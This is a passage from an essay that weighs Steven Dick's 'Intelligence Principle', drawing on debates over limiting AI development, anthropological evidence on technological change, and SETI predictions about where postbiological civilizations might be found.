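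In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama warned that brain science, drugs that control behaviour, longer lives and genetic engineering could lead to a "posthuman future". He wanted governments to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick points out that the effects of biotechnology are modest compared with what AI might do, so anyone persuaded by Fukuyama should have even more reason to restrain AI. Dick concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil may have underestimated the "moral and ethical brakes" on technology. He thinks the decades-long American dispute over abortion "pales in significance" beside the replacement of the human species.

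Dick replies that such objections ignore cultural evolution and may lose their force over the longer term "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". As it stands, this is circular, because he answers the objection that people might choose not to improve intelligence with the principle that they will. He needs an independent reason to expect such restraint to end.

Competition could supply one, since rival states may each build AI for fear of the other. This explains why a state would not stop alone, but not why two states could not stop together if each could check that the other had stopped. The only competitor Dick names is AI itself, and a society that has agreed not to build AI does not face it. The more serious threat to such an agreement is someone who builds AI in secret. As computers improve, a smaller group could do this, and inspectors would have to watch more people more closely.

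Defenders and critics of the Intelligence Principle can both find support in the current politics of AI. In September 2026 US Congress members Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, roughly the machine Tipler forecast, and seek agreements against building it anywhere. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and that OpenAI named neither a first limit nor anyone to enforce it. OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,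 wants Anthropic, which he runs, and its competitors to slow down, but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A defender could say that the principle predicts exactly this, since people who fear the technology keep building it because of their rivals, and capabilities are rising faster than before. A critic could answer that these people treat rivalry as a problem that agreements might solve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, for example, wants a pause while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and would resume development only if the talks failed.

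Even a successful agreement would have to last, which gives Dick's appeal to the longer term some force. Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of failing in any century. Its chance of surviving is 90% for a thousand years, 37% for ten thousand, and about one in 23,000 for a hundred thousand. If one failure would put artificial minds permanently in charge, almost every long-lived civilization will end up with them.

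The weak point in this calculation is that it keeps the risk constant at 1%. If the risk started at 1% and halved every century because the civilization learned from near misses and improved its inspections, the ban would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. Ćirković and his colleagues imagine a civilization with enough foresight to keep adding safeguards against its own decline. Such a civilization could also maintain a limit on its machines.

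## Whether the principle can be tested

Nobody can watch a civilization for a hundred thousand years to see whether it keeps a limit on its machines, so for now any test of the Intelligence Principle has to use the human past or what astronomers do and don't find.

### The human record

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2006) examined the human past in *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, a paper given at the same congress where Dick lectured on the postbiological universe. She was responding to a belief she had met in SETI writing, that technology develops as soon as a species is intelligent enough to produce it.

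Elaborate tools came long after the modern brain, and Denning thinks the likely causes were a worsening climate and changes in how people lived. During the last Ice Age, some communities gathered into larger groups, which became more territorial, settled down, divided up the work and made more elaborate tools. These changes reinforced one another and, in some places, led to states. Many other groups with the same mental capacities lived well by hunting and gathering with very little technology until political circumstances forced them to change. She concludes that there has been "no uniform endogenous trend towards greater technological complexity".

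Aboriginal Australians spent 40,000 years almost completely isolated, yet when taught mathematics they are as good at it as Europeans. The physicist Paul Davies could not see what the ability had been for. Denning sees no mystery, because people can use the same mental capacities in many ways, and written mathematics is only one of them.

Denning's paper does not discuss the Intelligence Principle and mentions Dick only as the co-editor of a book. Dick could reply that technology is not the same as knowledge. People who can find water in a desert know a great deal and have to teach it to their children. But if this counts as maintaining and perpetuating knowledge, every society that has survived has done it, and the principle cannot explain why only some of them built observatories.

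Denning says the Ice Age may have set off a change that was coming anyway, or the change might never have happened without it. Dick's principle depends on something like the first possibility being true. Denning doubts that anyone will ever have the data to decide between the two.

### Learning from others

Research on cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last, also gives less weight to individual cleverness. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives the example of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which got stuck in the ice in 1846. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit had survived for centuries with techniques learned from their elders.

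In 2004 Henrich published a model of how a group can lose such techniques. Everyone in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck. Average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is the skill lost in a typical copy and β measures how much the copies vary. A larger group produces more lucky copies, so skill grows only when N is big enough. The group needs about 600 people if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians apparently gave up bone tools and fishing after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

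Michelle Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies and found some support for a link between population size and the variety of tools. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, and Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. But Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue that population size does not explain past changes in culture. They find the models' assumptions unrealistic and the evidence from hunter-gatherers mixed.

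If Henrich is even partly right, a small society can lose knowledge while its members are trying to gain it. This happens in his model even though everyone is equally intelligent and tries to learn from the best. Dick could accept this and say that the drive for knowledge is always present, but population size determines how much knowledge a society gains or keeps. The drive would then be much the same everywhere, so it would not explain well why cultures differ.

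### One species is one case

Dick's better reply is that he means mainly the species, over the long term. Some human groups did develop science and computers, and their technology has since spread to most of the others. Denning agrees that the species as a whole is now highly technological.

A general pattern can survive many local exceptions. *The Contours of Cultural Evolution* compares human societies to a gas, in which the path of each molecule depends on countless accidents but the pressure of the whole follows a simple law. One example is Stephen Chrisomalis's study of how societies write numbers, which Denning describes in *Social Evolution* (2009), her chapter for Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture*. The societies' histories differed, but the overall trend was away from systems like Roman numerals, which repeat and add signs, and towards more compact ones like our own. Dick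 needs this sort of evidence, in which separate societies moved in the same direction.

Chrisomalis could compare many societies, but Dick has only one technological species to study. One inventive group is enough to advance a whole species technologically, so groups that took other paths don't count against his principle, however many there are. Applying the principle to species therefore protects it from Denning's evidence, but also rules out nearly all the evidence that could test it. In the same chapter, Denning recommends choosing propositions that we can check against data from Earth, and Dick would have to return to societies to do that.

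### Peril without a deadline

Dick's prediction about societies is also hard to test because he warns that they fail to raise their intelligence at their peril. A society that raises its intelligence fits the prediction, and so does one that holds back and declines. Only a society that held back and thrived would refute it. Even then, a defender could always say that its troubles were still to come, since Dick sets no time limit, or that it never had a real opportunity to raise its intelligence.

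The Amish are a possible counterexample. They end formal schooling at about fourteen and restrict the technology they use, yet their numbers in North America have grown from a few thousand in 1900 to about 400,000. They have limited their knowledge, if not their intelligence, and are flourishing. A defender could answer that they live under the protection of countries that have not limited theirs. That is a fair point, but it changes the unit being tested from the community to the country. If defenders can choose the unit after seeing the result, the principle will never fail a test.

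They could treat hunter-gatherers in the same way. Aboriginal Australians lived with relatively simple technology for at least 40,000 years, forty times as long as Dick allows for the whole transition to artificial minds. Then Europeans arrived and took their land. Whether this history counts for or against the principle depends on the date we choose as its end point.

It is also unclear what counts as peril. Denning describes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's theory that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, and that each increase in complexity takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually, leaving a problem unsolved takes fewer resources than solving it. On this view, a collapse can be a rational adaptation, and some people gain from it. A society that gave up its universities might lose knowledge and still be making a sensible choice.

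Dick's timetable for artificial minds has a deadline of around 2950 for humans, a thousand years after the first electronic computers. This is a real prediction, but nobody alive today can check it. It is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion, where he admits that we cannot predict the cultural evolution "even of our own species in the near future".

### Why silence fits

Dick uses the principle to work out how artificial minds would treat us. They would want more knowledge and intelligence, so they would be unlikely to spend time sending radio signals to less advanced cultures. But they would "incessantly attempt to increase their knowledge of emerging cultures", which might have taken unusual routes to science and mathematics. They would therefore watch and listen to us but say little, and they might be closer than we think.

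This account fits everything observed so far, because we would hear nothing whether such minds were studying us or did not exist. A radio signal would not be strong evidence against it either, because Dick allows that artificial minds may use radio among themselves and that some biological civilizations remain.

The principle also doesn't imply that the machines would keep quiet. Dick compares them to anthropologists, but anthropologists learn a lot by talking to people. He also quotes Shklovskii and Sagan's suggestion that long-lived machines would find interstellar conversation more rewarding than we would, since they could wait for the answers. Dick could just as easily have argued from a desire for knowledge that the machines would be talkative.

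### A prediction from the cost of computing

In 2006 Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, tried to get something more definite out of the principle. They reasoned that a civilization devoted to intelligence would care about computing, and that physics limits how much computing it can do with a given amount of energy:

I = E ÷ (kT ln 2)

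I is the largest number of bits that a computer can process with energy E, T is its temperature above absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With one joule, a computer can process at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at 300 K, roughly room temperature. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the limit is about 3.9 × 10²² bits, or about 110 times as many.

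No computer in the Galaxy can cool all the way to 2.7 K, because starlight warms it. Starlight gets weaker towards the edge of the Galaxy, and there are fewer exploding stars there to do damage. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expect advanced civilizations to migrate outwards until matter becomes too scarce. They don't see the outer Galaxy's shortage of heavy elements as a drawback, because stars make those elements by burning lighter ones very wastefully, and a civilization that controlled its own fusion would rather have the unburnt fuel.

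They list eight assumptions. Most are ordinary, such as that the laws of physics hold everywhere and that interstellar travel stays slow and expensive. The one they call most controversial is that advanced civilizations will maximize the efficiency of their information processing. They defend it by arguing that a civilization devoted to pleasure and one devoted to great achievements would both want as much computing as they could get.

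But wanting a lot of computing is different from wanting a lot per joule. A computer has to get rid of its heat, and cold surfaces radiate it extremely slowly. A square metre can radiate about 460 watts at 300 K, but only about three millionths of a watt at 2.7 K. Even though the colder computer uses less energy per bit, the warm square metre could process more than a million times as many bits per second. A patient civilization with limited fuel would choose the cold, and one that wanted answers quickly, perhaps because it had a rival, would not. We cannot tell from the Intelligence Principle which to expect.

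I am also not convinced that a patient civilization would need to go so far. By Ćirković and Bradbury's figures, starlight in our neighbourhood carries less than twice as much energy as the background radiation. By a rough calculation, a black object drifting here, far from any star, would settle at about 3.5 K. Computing at that temperature is already 85 times as efficient as at room temperature, and travelling to the edge of the Galaxy would add less than a third.

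One prediction is that radio searches aimed at nearby stars will find nothing. This has been right so far, though people who think we are alone predict the same. A more useful prediction is that astronomers may find signs of large-scale engineering around the edges of nearby spiral galaxies, probably in infrared light. Such a discovery would be hard to explain otherwise. Finding nothing would tell us much less, because colder, more efficient computers are harder to see.

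### Four futures from similar premises

Two years later, Ćirković took the argument about efficiency further in *Against the Empire* (2008), which contrasts two kinds of advanced civilization. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star. The "city-state" stays compact and concentrates on making efficient use of resources, mostly those of its own planetary system. Ćirković criticizes futurists for expecting artificial minds to keep the biological urge to breed and fill every space. He thinks they would have little reason to, since they would have no genes to pass on. He suggests that the Intelligence Principle could replace such urges.

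Dick pictures artificial minds or their robots roaming the Galaxy, perhaps as machines that copy themselves. Ćirković's city-states would also send out tiny probes to monitor their surroundings, but a galaxy full of self-copying machines should be much easier to notice than a few civilizations that waste almost nothing.

Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, regards civilization as a set of technologies that make up for our limits, such as writing for poor memory and telescopes for weak eyesight. A mind with perfect memory, unlimited senses and no fear of death would need none of them. He expects successful civilizations to create minds close to this ideal and then abandon technology, leaving no trace. The weak point is that any mind running on matter has to use energy and get rid of heat, and an artificial mind could hardly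 do without its hardware.

| Version | What advanced minds do | What we should observe |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | Roam, study younger cultures, seldom signal to them | Few or no messages, possibly probes nearby |
| Ćirković and Bradbury | Move their computers to the cold outer Galaxy | No signals from nearby stars, possibly engineering at the edges of galaxies |
| Ćirković's city-state | Stay compact and waste almost nothing | Almost nothing, apart from tiny probes |
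| Vinn | Give up technology | Nothing |

All four assume that minds keep improving. They disagree about where to look, and whether looking is worthwhile, because each adds its own guess about what such minds would do next. If a search at the edge of the Galaxy failed, it would be natural to give up the guess behind that search and keep the Intelligence Principle.

### A guide for searches

In the 2008 article where he admits to lacking "deductive rigour", Dick adds that nobody has argued rigorously for the existence of extraterrestrials either. He wants searchers to look more widely, for example beyond Earth-like planets.

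This defence is good but limited. Searchers have to assume something about what they are looking for, and the usual assumption, that aliens resemble us, has no better evidence. Denning doubts such extrapolations but thinks bold conjectures are legitimate in SETI because a successful search would test them. An idea that is probably wrong can also be worth pursuing if doing so costs little. For example, checking existing infrared surveys for odd sources is cheap compared with building a new telescope.

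The defence gives a reason to search away from planets, but it does not show that the idea is likely to be true. It also does not support Dick's figure of one biological civilization in a million or justify his confidence in his timetable.

### A version that could fail

Defenders could make the principle testable by stating, before they see the evidence, whom it covers and when its predictions should come true. The exact numbers they choose are arbitrary. They might predict that once a method of raising intelligence, in brains or machines, is safe and cheap enough for most countries, nine in ten of those countries will be using it within a century, and the others will have lost wealth, people or independence compared with similar countries. For other planets, they might predict that at least 99% of civilizations more than 1,000 years past their first computers are mainly artificial.

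| Observation | Effect on this version |
|---|---|
| Countries without serious rivals adopt the method as readily as the rest | For, because the drive does not depend on rivalry |
| Countries that refuse fall behind, and most later change their minds | For |
| A third of countries refuse for a century and do just as well | Against |
| Most countries use the method for a while, then decide they are intelligent enough | Against |
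| Astronomers find several old civilizations, nearly all artificial | For |
| Astronomers find several old civilizations, mostly biological | Against |
| Astronomers find nothing | Neither |

The test on countries could begin this century, but the test on civilizations may never begin. Its first results would need careful interpretation, because biological civilizations might be easier to find. If they are one in a million, as Dick calculates, but 10,000 times easier to detect, about 1% of discoveries would be biological. One such discovery would cast doubt on his figure, and if the next one were also biological, the figure would be very hard to defend.
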